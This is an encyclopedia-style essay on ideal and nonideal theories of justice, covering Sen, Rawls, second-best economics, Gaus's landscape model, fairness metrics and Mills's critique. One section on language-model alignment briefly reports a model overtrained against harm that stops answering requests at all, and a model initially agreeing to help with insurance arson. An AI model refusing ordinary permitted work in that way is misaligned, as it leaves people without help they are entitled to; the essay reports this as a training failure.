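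*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* accepts that an ideal is not sufficient for comparing imperfect options, and the dispute has mostly been about whether it is necessary. We can compare the heights of two mountains without referring to the tallest one, but we compare copies of a painting by how closely they match the original. The logic of "more" and "less" allows both kinds of comparison, so which kind applies to justice depends on what justice is.

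The example of slavery shows that the ideal lacks epistemic priority, but Rawls never claimed that it had it. He thought that theorists should revise their principles and their judgements about particular injustices in light of each other, and he treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable theory must accommodate. His defenders claim instead that the ideal has explanatory priority. People could tell hot water from cold long before anyone knew what heat was. Similarly, people may recognise that abolition is an improvement without knowing what makes it one, and the explanation may be that abolition brings a society closer to the ideal.

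If that is right, ideal theory seems to have methodological priority. Theorists want criteria for hard cases, such as whether a society becomes more just when it gives up some freedom of association for greater equality of income, though nobody needs a theory to condemn slavery. If the correct criterion refers to an ideal, they should work out the ideal first. Philosophers who prefer to reason from case to case, without general criteria, can reject this conclusion. Others object that Sen's own method gives inconsistent answers, or none, when several principles of justice conflict. Simmons's reply to Sen concerns the path of reform rather than the ranking of societies.

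### The theorem of second best

The claim of explanatory priority depends on whether options closer to the ideal are better. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that in markets they often are not. A market has to meet several conditions to be fully efficient, and when it cannot meet one of them, meeting more of the others does not always make it more efficient. The best option still available, called the second best, may be quite unlike the ideal.

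Suppose one firm is the only seller of a product whose manufacture pollutes a river. If it makes *Q* units, it can sell them at a price of 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 60 worth of harm to people downstream, so the full cost of a unit is 80. Buyers value the first unit at almost 100 and each further unit a little less, which makes the total value of *Q* units 100*Q* − *Q*²/2. Subtracting the full cost of 80*Q* gives the welfare that the market produces:

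Welfare = 20*Q* − *Q*²/2

Prices and taxes do not appear in the formula because they only move money from one person to another. Welfare is highest when *Q* is 20, since the twentieth unit is worth 80 to its buyer and costs 80 in all.

In an ideal version of this market, competition would push the price down to what a unit costs the seller, and a tax of 60 per unit would make sellers pay for the harm their pollution does. At the outset there is neither competition nor a tax. The monopolist earns a profit of 80 − *Q* on each of *Q* units, so its total profit is highest when it makes 40. A reformer could end the monopoly, tax the pollution, or do both.

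| Policy | Conditions of the ideal met | Units made | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | None | 40 | 0 |
| End the monopoly only | Competition | 80 | −1,600 |
| Tax pollution at 60 only | Tax equal to harm | 10 | 150 |
| Do both | Both | 20 | 200 |
| Keep the monopoly, tax at 40 | None | 20 | 200 |

Ending the monopoly removes one of the market's two faults but makes matters much worse. The monopolist overcharged its customers, but its high price also limited output and therefore pollution. Competition without a tax doubles output and pollution. Imposing only the tax does help, so some partial reforms are worthwhile. But the theorem shows that a reformer cannot identify them by counting how many conditions of the ideal each would satisfy.

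The last row of the table is the most awkward for anyone who ranks markets by counting the conditions they meet. Suppose the firm holds a patent and nobody can end its monopoly. A tax of 60 reduces output too far, because the monopolist already keeps it below the competitive level. With a tax of 40, the firm makes 20 units and welfare reaches 200, exactly as in the ideal market. The monopoly keeps a profit of 400 that competition would have removed, so a government that cared about who gets the money might object. But this market, which meets neither condition, is as efficient as one that meets both.

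### Institutions that an ideal society would lack

Philosophers, among them Hammerton and Patra in 2024, have extended this reasoning beyond economics. Political philosophers usually use it against the assumption of full compliance. A perfectly just society in which everyone behaves justly has no victims of discrimination, and so no courts to compensate them. An actual society could therefore become more like the ideal by closing such courts. Few people would think this made it more just, since it has the courts only because injustice remains.

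Some opponents of affirmative action reason this way. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) recall their argument, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised. These opponents picture a just society as one that takes no notice of race, and infer that existing institutions should do the same. But where officials and employers have long treated people differently by race, ending affirmative action could leave the effects of that treatment in place and remove the means of correcting them.

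Defenders of the ideal as a benchmark can answer that these critics misdescribe it. Laurence compares a just society to a body with a good immune system, not to one that never meets an infection. Some people in it would still do wrong, and it would have courts and other ways to stop the wrong from spreading. Closing the courts would then be a departure from the ideal. Rawls's argument about taxation partly supports this picture, since he concluded that even a just society may need penalties to assure citizens that others are paying their taxes.

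However, a society with some injustice and good courts seems less just than one with no injustice. A government may reasonably choose an attainable long-term goal, but a benchmark does not have to be attainable, so it is hard to see why it should allow for any wrongdoing. Redescribing the ideal also helps defend only those institutions that a healthy society would need. It does little to defend a commission that pays reparations for a century of land seizures, because a society that was excellent at resisting injustice would never have seized the land. Nor can anyone work out how many judges a violent country should employ from the number that a peaceful one would have.

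### Measuring the distance differently

Another reply is to keep the ideal unchanged and reject the way critics measure distance from it. The society that keeps its courts differs from the ideal in its institutions, but it has less oppression than it would have without them. If oppression is what matters, keeping the courts brings the society closer to the ideal.

The same approach works for the polluting firm. Counting conditions puts the options in the wrong order, but measuring the distance between actual output and the ideal output of 20 puts them in the right one. Welfare can be written as 200 − (*Q* − 20)²/2, so it depends only on that distance and falls as the distance grows. The monopoly taxed at 60 misses the ideal output by 10 units, the untaxed monopoly by 20, and competition without a tax by 60, so the taxed monopoly has the highest welfare and untaxed competition the lowest.

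But finding the ideal output of 20 units requires knowing both the values and the costs, because it is the output at which the value of another unit no longer exceeds its full cost. Anyone who knows the values and costs can work out directly that 40 units produce more welfare than 80, so the ideal is redundant. It gives the right ranking only because the theorist used a prior standard to identify it.

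Barrett, who has developed this objection at length, argues that the ideal is redundant for two reasons. First, theorists usually identify an ideal by asking which society best realises certain basic values, such as freedom or equality, and they could use those values to compare imperfect societies directly. Second, they need a measure of how far each society is from the ideal, and a good measure makes the ideal unnecessary. If societies come closer to the ideal as oppression falls, it is enough to say that less oppression is better. A defender could instead define closeness as closeness in justice, but this only repeats the ranking she set out to explain.

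Knowing the ideal would help us compare imperfect options if it lay somewhere in the middle of a scale that matters for its own sake, so that both more and less would be worse. Output has an ideal point like this, but nobody cares about output for its own sake. Barrett reports never having found a plausible principle of justice with this structure. Punishment may be an exception, since a sentence can be too long or too short for the crime. But a judge can tell that ten years is too long for shoplifting without any picture of a perfectly just society, so the benchmark is much narrower than the one Rawls had in mind.

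### Wiens, Erman and Möller

David Wiens published a general version of the redundancy argument in 2015, and Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised it in 2022. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2022), Wiens concedes that their criticisms are largely correct and rebuilds the argument to avoid them.

Wiens distinguishes a theory of justice from an evaluative standard, his term for a list of basic values and their relative importance. On his account, a theorist arrives at an ideal theory by imagining various societies where certain favourable assumptions hold, such as that citizens want to comply with just rules, and using her standard to pick the best one. Her ideal theory is the set of principles that this society puts into practice.

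Wiens reports that Erman and Möller doubt anyone can say which society is best without already relying on a theory of justice, and that they suggest Rawls's two principles might serve as both the theory and the standard. Wiens answers that this would make the case for the principles circular, since the reason to accept them would be that a society which follows them is the one that best follows them. In Rawls's own argument, the parties choose principles by a different standard, their interest in liberty, social equality, welfare and so on.

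Wiens then argues that the right balance between values can depend on the circumstances. A cap on political donations, for example, may be worth the loss of freedom in a country where a few families own most of the wealth, but might restrict people for no benefit in one where fortunes are roughly equal. A theorist who has worked out her principles for the equal country does not yet know whether they rank a capped and an uncapped system correctly for the unequal one. To find out, she has to ask what balance between freedom and equality is right there. She can then use that balance to rank the two systems, and checking the ranking against her ideal theory would add nothing.

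A follower of Rawls will find it hard to reject the premise that circumstances can change the relative importance of values, because Rawls himself gives liberty strict priority only under favourable conditions. A utilitarian can reject it, since she gives welfare the same importance everywhere. But she doesn't need an ideal to rank societies, because she can compare any two by their welfare.

Wiens allows that an ideal theory can still rule out some standards. If a theorist is confident that a certain society would be perfectly just, her principles for imperfect conditions must be consistent with that judgement. Judgements that an imagined society would be perfectly unjust, and judgements about historical cases, constrain her principles in the same way, so ideal theory has some relevance to comparisons but no special status. In a later book manuscript, *The Best and the Rest*, Wiens (2024)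 argues that models of ideal societies help to clarify what words such as "equality" and "freedom" mean, but give no reason to accept one claim about what people should do over another.

A benchmark also shows how much improvement remains possible, which a ranking alone cannot. A regulator who has taxed the polluting monopoly at 60 knows that welfare has risen from 0 to 150. If she also knows that the market could yield at most 200, she can decide whether the remaining 50 is worth the trouble of further reform. She doesn't need the ideal to compare the two outcomes, but its use in this decision is a good reason to calculate it when that is easy, which it rarely is for whole societies.

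### Fairness metrics

Fazelpour and Lipton found the benchmark claim in computer science research on whether software treats people fairly when it helps decide whom to hire, admit or release on parole. They say this research usually starts with an ideal of fairness, such as the idea that a person's sex or race should make no difference to the outcome. The researchers turn the ideal into a fairness metric, a number that measures how far two groups are from parity, and then adjust the software to be as useful as possible while keeping that number small. In effect, they treat the distance from parity as the amount of injustice, and reducing that distance as the remedy.

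Fazelpour and Lipton argue that the method has the same problem as the benchmark in political philosophy. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, achieves perfect parity but wrongs many of them. In American higher education, the proportions of students violate parity both between white and East Asian students and between white and black students. Discrimination helps explain the disparity between white and black students, while the other disparity appears to favour East Asian students despite the discrimination they have faced. A metric that measures only the size of a gap cannot distinguish these cases, though they call for different responses.

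Their example of graduate admissions is close to a case of second best. One might think that in a just world, universities would both ignore applicants' sex and admit men and women at equal rates. Some methods try to impose both conditions at once. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues used data from a computer science programme to show that software barred from using sex as an input will use related facts instead, such as an applicant's subfield.

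Suppose that 100 people apply to work on machine learning, 80 of them men, and 100 apply to work on human-computer interaction, 80 of them women. The programme accepts 40% of applicants in machine learning and 20% in human-computer interaction, with the same rate for both sexes within each field, so it admits 36 men and 24 women. Software given only the applicants' subfields can close this gap by accepting 30% in each. The programme then admits 30 men and 30 women, which is no disparity under the metric. But the number of women admitted in machine learning, where they are scarcest, falls from eight to six.

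Mathematicians have also proved that several popular fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that no single decision-maker can undo all the effects of an unjust society at the same time, which is a more modest conclusion than some readers' view that fairness is impossible. An employer controls only its own decisions. When closing one gap widens another, the employer needs a basis for choosing which to close, and the ideal of parity does not provide one. This is close to Sen's point that an ideal is not enough for comparing imperfect options.

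A defender of benchmarks could answer that parity was the wrong thing to measure, much as the number of conditions was for the polluting firm. Fazelpour and Lipton would partly agree. They consider parity metrics useful for detecting disparities that deserve investigation, but object that companies treat a good score as proof that a system is fair. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, relied on a single parity metric to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Fazelpour and Lipton argue that people must find out what caused a disparity and who is responsible for correcting it before they can choose a better measure.

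### Training on comparisons

Cameron Pattison thinks the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offers a successful alternative to the benchmark. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (2025), an early draft of an article published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison argues that developers align these models, that is, get them to pursue what their developers or users intend, without any conception of perfect justice.

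Pattison's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better or less harmful one. From many such choices, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Nobody has to describe a perfect answer. Testers also try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and developers correct what they find, so the work is more about moving away from bad behaviour than towards an ideal. Pattison reports that models have become much better at resisting toxic requests. He calls alignment "rare, high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory" in the abstract of the published article.

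Successful training on comparisons is strong evidence that people can rank answers without first describing a perfect one, but hardly anybody in the debate denies this. It also counts to some extent against methodological priority, since developers made progress without working out an ideal. It has little bearing on explanatory priority, because an annotator may reliably pick the better of two answers whether or not closeness to an ideal makes it better, just as a cook can tell which pan is hotter without a theory of heat. The redundancy objection addresses explanatory priority directly, and its strength doesn't depend on evidence from language models.

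People who work without an ideal can still have a standard. Pattison notes that a model trained too heavily against harmful answers stops answering requests altogether, which he takes as evidence that it has learned to avoid harm rather than to pursue justice. But the developers regard such a model as a failure, because they want it to be helpful as well as harmless. To correct it, they have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and Wiens includes this kind of weighting in an evaluative standard.

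The annotators' choices may also depend on a standard that somebody else set. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that their judgements could have: extending the designers' views about what a model should say, providing evidence about some moral or social fact, or carrying authority of their own. In the first role, a standard exists before the comparisons begin, and the annotators only apply it to new cases.

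Written principles are a harder test of Pattison's account. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic uses a set of principles, which it calls a constitution, to guide a model's behaviour across many areas. As Pattison explains the original method, a model might first agree to help a user burn down his house for the insurance money. Developers then show it one of the principles, ask it to criticise its answer using that principle, and have it write a better answer, which they use for training. A model guided by the principles also replaces human annotators in judging which answers are less harmful. OpenAI uses a related method, with a separate model judging answers against the company's written safety policy.

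Pattison replies that these documents do not describe an ideal. Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen their first 16 or so principles ad hoc, and they developed many of them by trial and error. Later versions drew on sources as different as the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. Most of the principles forbid particular harms. One calls for the answer that is "as harmless and ethical as possible", but this provides a way to compare answers without describing a perfect one. Pattison adds that if a list of principles covers everything developers care about, an ideal of justice behind it would be redundant.

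He seems right that such constitutions are not ideal theory, but they weaken the part of his argument that treats comparison as enough on its own. The published abstract counts the "lack of fixed principles" among the strengths of preference-based methods. In constitutional training, developers write the principles first, and the comparisons follow from them. Developers can revise a principle that produces bad results, but until they do, it determines which answer is better. If this training works, it supports Sen's view that people can do without a picture of perfection, but it doesn't support the idea that they can do without principles.

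Pattison's definition of ideal theory also makes his conclusion easy to reach. He reserves the term for attempts to describe perfect justice before acting, and few engineers have ever begun that way. If developers wrote a constitution that described in detail how an exemplary assistant would behave, and scored actual models by how closely they resembled it, they would be using an ideal as a benchmark even if the constitution never mentioned justice. Pattison accepts that written constitutions leave room for something like this. Some researchers already use an ideal to judge training methods, though not individual answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites work by Gölz and colleagues that measures how far a method can fall short of the greatest total benefit to users. They use the ideal as the regulator does, to find out how much there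 is still to gain.

Better resistance to toxic requests does not settle who is entitled to set the standard. According to MINT's summary, *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither human feedback nor constitutional training gives a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 research papers and found that most did not define values and used people's preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. The negotiators could agree that an assistant must not flatter its users into bad investments even if they did not agree on what a perfect assistant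 would be like.

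## The ideal as a long-term goal

Reformers who can rank their options without an ideal may still need one to decide which option to take, because the best choice this year may not lead to further improvement, while a worse one may make possible something better than either. A defender of a flawed principle can therefore also reply that people should put up with the flaw for now because the principle leads to a state in which the flaw disappears. The library's defender might argue that borrowers will learn to return books only if the library trusts them, so the library should accept several years of losses until the town can do without deposits.

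Rawls wrote that until someone identifies the ideal, nonideal theory "lacks an objective, an aim". Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, explains Rawls's worry that reformers without a long-term goal will miss larger gains while they make small ones.

### How an improvement can block a better one

Simmons gave this argument its best-known form. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) quotes Simmons's warning that remedies for particular injustices may "retard", "stall" or "permanently block" movement towards overall justice. Barrett rejects Simmons's conclusion but accepts the warning because institutions affect one another.

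Changes that would each help on their own may do harm together. Either more generous benefits or open borders might make a country more just, but some people fear that doing both would bring down the benefits system because of the cost of supporting new arrivals. The order of changes matters too. Even if the two policies could work together, opening the borders first might turn voters against generous benefits. A reform can also provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did, or create a group with an interest in keeping things as they are. If the library hires a clerk to collect deposits and pays her from forfeited deposits, then ten years later she will have a reason to oppose lending on trust.

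Simmons concludes that reformers need to know the final goal. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) restates the argument in terms of Sen's mountains. Climbers who always walk uphill may finish on a minor summit. To reach the highest one, they must know where it is and which paths to it are open, and some of those paths go downhill for a while. In politics, the right reform may therefore make a society less just, or less like the ideal, for a time. Simmons accepts that some steps towards the ideal are impermissible or require too great a sacrifice.

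The argument excuses a flaw only if removing it now would make the better state harder or slower to reach. Barrett points out that if every improvement also brought the ideal closer, reformers could reach it without ever having identified it. The library's defender therefore has to show that deposits would stop borrowers from becoming trustworthy. It is not enough that deposits would be unnecessary once borrowers were trustworthy, because the town can collect them until then.

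### Gaus's landscape

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus grants that reformers want to reach perfect justice and asks what they would have to know to get there. He imagines all possible societies arranged so that those with similar institutions are next to each other. Each society's height is its score for justice.

As Wiens explains, the shape of this landscape determines whether reformers need an ideal. If it has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, they can reach the top by always going up, and Sen is right. If it is so jagged that a society's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores, any small step may end in disaster, and an ideal helps only people who can judge every society with great precision. Simmons is right only about landscapes between these extremes, where small steps have fairly predictable results but the nearest peak may not be the highest.

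Ruggedness comes from the links between institutions. Gaus (2018), in a reply to critics of the book, explains this with a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism has *N* genes and each gene is linked to *K* others. When *K* is 0, each gene adds a fixed amount to the organism's fitness, so organisms that differ in one gene are similarly fit. When every gene is linked to every other, changing one can alter the effects of them all, so an organism's fitness can't be used to predict the fitness of organisms that differ from it in one gene. Gaus thinks institutions have many such links.

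His example is a country that has to organise four areas of economic life, each by a market, a bureaucracy or a vote. That makes 81 possible societies (3⁴), and with ten areas there would be 59,049. A democratic socialist might score four of the 81 like this:

| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
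| Vote on public goods | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Officials set incomes | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods makes the country more like the ideal. But while the market still sets incomes, the rich may dominate the vote, and the country becomes less just. Letting officials set incomes makes it more just, but Gaus supposes that the socialist regards rule by experts as a move away from the ideal of self-government. The country has to choose between a nearby, fairly certain gain in justice and a distant ideal that it may be wrong about. Gaus calls this "The Choice" and argues that it is almost certain to arise once a society has enough linked institutions.

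Gaus thinks that the socialist cannot rely on the figure of 100, because people have reliable knowledge only of societies close to their own. When economists wrongly predict the effect of a higher minimum wage, they can correct their model, but nobody can test a model of a society that has never existed. A mistake about one institution also distorts predictions about every institution linked to it. Even without such links, a forecaster who is right about each change nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of being right about all ten of ten independent changes (0.9¹⁰). Gaus expects that a society that came closer to its ideal would drastically revise its view of the ideal.

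### Nine societies in a row

A simpler case shows how the choice depends on time and certainty. Nine possible societies in a row have justice scores of 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1, 4, 8 and 10. A country starts at the second society and can move one place in each period. It can stop at the third society, which scores 6, or continue to the ninth, which scores 10.

| Period | Society reached by walking on | Its score | Total from walking on | Total from stopping at the third |
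|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Fourth | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | Fifth | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | Sixth | 1 | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | Seventh | 4 | 19 | 30 |
| 6 | Eighth | 8 | 27 | 36 |
| 7 | Ninth | 10 | 37 | 42 |
| 8 | Ninth | 10 | 47 | 48 |
| 9 | Ninth | 10 | 57 | 54 |

The country reaches the ninth society after seven periods. By then the walk has yielded a total of 37, while stopping would have yielded 42. The walk moves ahead only in the ninth period.

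Now suppose that the ninth society might score 2 instead of 10. If *p* is the chance that it scores 10, its expected score is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, which is more than 6 only when *p* is more than one half. This comparison ignores the losses on the way. If the country counts those losses and has to stay in the ninth society whatever its score, *p* must exceed about 58% for the walk to be worthwhile over twenty periods, and 87.5% over nine.

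The result changes if the country can retreat from a disappointing ninth society to the eighth. The walk would then be ahead from the fourteenth period onwards, even if the ninth society was certain to score 2. A follower of Gaus would answer that the eighth society's score of 8 is hardly more reliable than the ninth's 10, since the eighth is almost as far from the country's present society.

The example leaves out a good deal. It assumes that reformers can assign a probability to their success, whereas Gaus thinks they mostly have useful probabilities only for societies near their own. It gives every period the same weight and lets high scores in later periods make up for a period of grave injustice. It also includes only one path of reform, and a country that stops at the third society can resume at any time. No improvement blocks a later one, so the example doesn't reflect Simmons's warning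 that this can happen.

### Objections to the model

Barrett finds a similar gap in Gaus's own model, which assumes that a society makes progress towards another whenever it becomes more like that other society. A country's ideal might include both open borders and generous benefits. If the country opens its borders and so loses the support it needs for generous benefits, it becomes more like its ideal but less likely ever to reach it.

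Whether a theorist faces Gaus's choice between improving society and moving toward the ideal also depends on how the theorist arranges the societies. If we simply count differences, the society in which officials set incomes is as far from the socialist's ideal as the present one, since each differs from the ideal in three areas. Gaus describes another arrangement, in which that society lies between the present one and the ideal. Letting officials set incomes is then both an improvement and a step toward the ideal, so the theorist does not have to choose. Gaus takes this as a reason to listen to people who see the problem differently, because they may notice a way to the ideal that others miss. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) observes, however, that although diverse societies may see more possibilities, they disagree about what they are looking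 for. A less sympathetic reader might conclude that the choice reflects the theorist's arrangement more than the societies themselves.

The scores raise a further difficulty, because to weigh a loss of 10 points now against a gain of 50 later, reformers have to know how much better one society is than another, not just which is better. Wiens calls this a strong assumption. He adds that Gaus does not explain how a theorist arrives at the scores, so the model cannot show whether a society's score of 100 is correct. Gaus replies that he left this out on purpose so that the model would fit any theory of justice.

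Wiens also thinks that Gaus asks too much of ideal theorists. On Wiens's reading, Gaus's book requires them always to insist on pursuing the ideal, since otherwise there would be no point in describing it. But a theorist might use an ideal to find out what a country would give up in the long run by making a local improvement, and then recommend the improvement anyway. In his later reply, Gaus says only that theorists must often choose the ideal over local improvements if it is to give much guidance. This weaker claim is easier to accept, but neither claim helps a theorist who knows too little about the ideal to say what the country would be giving up.

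### Who bears the cost

The totals for the nine societies combine some people's losses with other people's gains. If each period lasts ten years, someone who dies fifty years into the walk will have had only losses from it, compared with stopping at the third society. Many of the people who live in the society that scores 10 will be born after the walk begins. The country may be wrong to impose those losses even if the total is favourable, which is why Rawls requires steps towards the ideal to be morally permissible as well as effective.

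Barrett suggests limits for experiments in social reform. Reformers should not impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, or let the burdens fall systematically on groups already disadvantaged. The same limits must apply to the long-term pursuit of an ideal, which burdens people more and is less certain to benefit them. This is awkward for the library's defender, because when a library loses a fifth of its stock in a year, the readers who suffer most are those who cannot buy books, the same people she wanted to help by lending without deposits.

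Moen argues that the ideal itself supplies a limit of this kind. On his reading, Rawls assumes full compliance to work out how much each person would have to contribute to a just society if everyone did their part. That amount is a fair share, and institutions may not demand more when some people refuse to contribute. Suppose a library needs 1,000 hours of work a year from its 100 members, or ten hours each. If 20 refuse, the remaining 80 would each have to give 12.5 hours. On this view, the library may ask them for the extra 2.5 hours but may not require it.

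This applies Murphy's view of famine relief to institutions, and consequentialists object to both. They think people should do whatever produces the best results, which may include work that others have left undone. Moen himself would weigh fairness against other values, but he argues that the ideal is useful even if no one reaches it. He doubts that it can also serve as a long-term goal, because people will find ways around any rules that officials derive from it. Enforcing such rules can leave everyone worse off and may even make a society less fair.

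### Solving problems and keeping options open

Many critics of the ideal as a goal think reformers should start with identified injustices, find their causes and look for remedies. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats such remedies as hypotheses to test in practice. Wiens advises reformers to avoid harmful interactions as far as they can and to "keep open possibilities for future improvement" (quoted in Barrett).

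Barrett thinks this is broadly right but does not go far enough, because Simmons's warning applies to reformers who look only at the problem in front of them. He proposes that they also try to make their society "better at getting better", even if they have no final goal. A society improves in this way when it learns more from its reforms and can more easily keep the ones that work and drop the ones that fail. It may then be worth choosing a slightly less just reform because people will learn more from it, or rejecting an attractive one because it would be hard to reverse. Some of Barrett's allies want a democratic government to run such experiments and vote on the results, while others want many local authorities to try different rules at the same time.

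A town with two library branches could lend on trust at one and take deposits at the other, under a rule that expires after a year unless the council renews it. The town could then check the defender's claim that trust makes borrowers reliable. If she is wrong, and the branch that lends on trust started with 500 books, it would lose about 108 of them, whereas the town would have lost 215 by lending on trust at both branches.

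Barrett answers the objection that it is as hard to tell which reforms will help later ones as it is to find the ideal. He argues that reformers can look for particular obstacles, such as the influence of the rich over which laws change, and try to remove them without working out which society would be best at improving itself. They must still make predictions about backlash and vested interests, but over a much shorter period. He admits that his case depends on institutions being linked closely enough that no one can plot a course to the ideal, but not so closely that deliberate reform becomes guesswork.

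Problem-solvers may also settle on a local peak. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, explains that defenders of the ideal see no reason to assume that our current peak is a high one. In the row of nine societies, a cautious country at the third would try the fourth, find it worse and go back. It could repeat this many times without learning that the ninth scores 10.

Gaus accepts that any single view of justice "is apt to get stuck at poor local optima". He compares this to a manufacturer whose research teams mostly make small improvements to an existing product. Sony had teams working on the best possible Betamax video recorder, but no small improvement would have turned it into a laser disc. A sensible manufacturer therefore also pays a few people to work on something radically different, though it cannot say how likely they are to succeed.

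A society can do something similar by letting small groups of volunteers live by an ideal that the rest do not share. The risks then fall on people who have accepted them, and the majority can carry on with ordinary reforms. But Barrett warns that what works on a small scale may not work for a whole society. If the library lends on trust only to people who sign up for the experiment, it will probably get nearly all its books back, but the town will learn little about whether everyone else would return theirs.

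## The charge that idealization hides injustice

A town learns little about its other borrowers from a trial with volunteers, because people who sign up to be trusted are not typical. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a similar worry that theorists of justice often describe people who are independent and able to look after themselves, then apply the resulting principles to people who are neither. The "ideal conditions" in which a principle has no flaws may then be ones that some people already enjoy, while everyone else bears the flaws.

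O'Neill (1993), in *Justice, gender and international boundaries*, uses poor women in vulnerable economies as her test case. She finds that discussions of women's issues idealize autonomy and independence, while discussions of sovereignty idealize the boundaries of states. Men come closer than women to the first ideal, and rich countries closer than poor ones to the second. O'Neill blames these fictitious premises rather than abstraction, and theorists can avoid them.

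Suppose a theorist holds that a wage is just if the worker agreed to it, because he assumes that workers are independent and can always refuse. A woman with three children, no savings and only one employer within reach accepts half the usual wage. The theorist has to call her wage just, even though his assumption is false of her. He could instead hold that a wage is just only if the worker was in a position to refuse it. This principle is equally abstract, since it mentions neither women nor children, but under it her wage is unjust, while the same wage may be just for a student with several other offers. As O'Neill (1990) argued in an earlier version of the essay, abstract principles do not require uniform treatment.

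### Mills's list

Mills (2005), in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, uses O'Neill's distinction to criticize mainstream political philosophy. He says an "ideal model" can be either a simplified description of how something actually works or a model of how it ought to work. A descriptive model of a library has to include the missing books, which the idealized model leaves out. The worse the library is run, the less anyone can learn about it from the idealized model.

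Mills has no quarrel with moral ideals as such, and his own nonideal theory also makes moral claims. He objects to relying on idealization "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Brännmark (2025), in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology*, restates the six features that Mills considers typical of ideal theory:

1. Society consists of separate, equal individuals with no important differences between them.
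2. These individuals have completely unrealistic capacities.
3. The theorist says little or nothing about past oppression, its legacy, or oppression that continues now.
4. Basic institutions appear without the ways in which they disadvantage women, the poor and racial minorities.
5. People see their society clearly, apart from some self-interested bias and the ordinary difficulty of understanding the world.
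6. Everyone complies with just rules.

A theory can belong to the family without having all six features. Much of the debate about Rawls concerns full compliance, which is only the last of them. Mills cares more about the silence on oppression. Philosophers who describe a society that never had a racial hierarchy have no reason to ask what a society that did have one would owe its victims. They may not notice the omission, partly because they also overlook how their own position affects what they see, which is the fifth feature.

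Mills thinks that ideal theory reflects the experience of the white, middle- and upper-class men who dominate academic philosophy, and that it "can only serve the interests of the privileged". His attack combines three charges that need different evidence: that ideal theory is useless for dealing with actual injustice, that it misleads people about what to do, and that it is ideological, in that its distortions help to keep unjust arrangements in place. The charges of uselessness and ideology are hard to combine. Stahl (2022), in *What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?*, points out that a theory with no influence on politics, like pure mathematics, would be no obstacle to justice.

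### A company that ignores race

Colour-blind policy is a good test of the charges. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), a book about racial segregation in the United States, Elizabeth Anderson criticizes colour-blind arguments against affirmative action. She warns that ideal theory can lead people to misdiagnose a problem. They may then mistake a remedy for part of the problem.

In a hypothetical town, half the population is black. The largest company refused for decades to hire black workers, and only 5% of its staff are black. Its present managers are unprejudiced and hire whomever the staff recommend, regardless of race. But the town's neighbourhoods are still segregated, so employees recommend someone of their own race nine times out of ten. If *s* is the present black share of the staff, the black share of new recruits is 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), or 0.1 + 0.8*s*. A company with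 the same rule but no history of exclusion would have started with a staff that was half black.

| Time | Black share, no past exclusion | Black share, past exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 5% |
| After the whole staff has changed once | 50% | 14% |
| After it has changed twice | 50% | 21% |
| After it has changed three times | 50% | 27% |

The same rule therefore works well in one company and badly in the other, although everyone in both now complies with it. Full compliance does not remove the flaw, which comes from what earlier managers did. The second company could try to correct this by sending recruiters to black neighbourhoods, but its managers would then have to take notice of race. If they ignore race so thoroughly that they keep no records of it, they may never discover the problem.

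A defender of colour-blindness can answer that the recommendations are to blame, and that the company could advertise its jobs openly without mentioning race. That might work here, and it is a fair objection to the view that every remedy must be race-conscious. But the managers would first need a reason to look for a fault in a procedure that treats everyone alike, and open advertising would not make up for poor schools in the segregated neighbourhoods.

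The defender can also point out that the gap closes by itself. It shrinks by a fifth each time the staff changes, so the black share comes within five points of half after ten changes. If each change takes a decade, this will take a century, and by then the people the company turned away, and most of their children, will be dead.

### Whether the ideal gives any help

The colour-blind ideal gives the managers guidance, so it is not exactly useless, but the guidance is wrong. Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who has applied Rawls's principles to poor black neighbourhoods in American cities, replies more generally to the charge of uselessness. He argues that nobody can call an arrangement unjust without relying on some principle that it violates.

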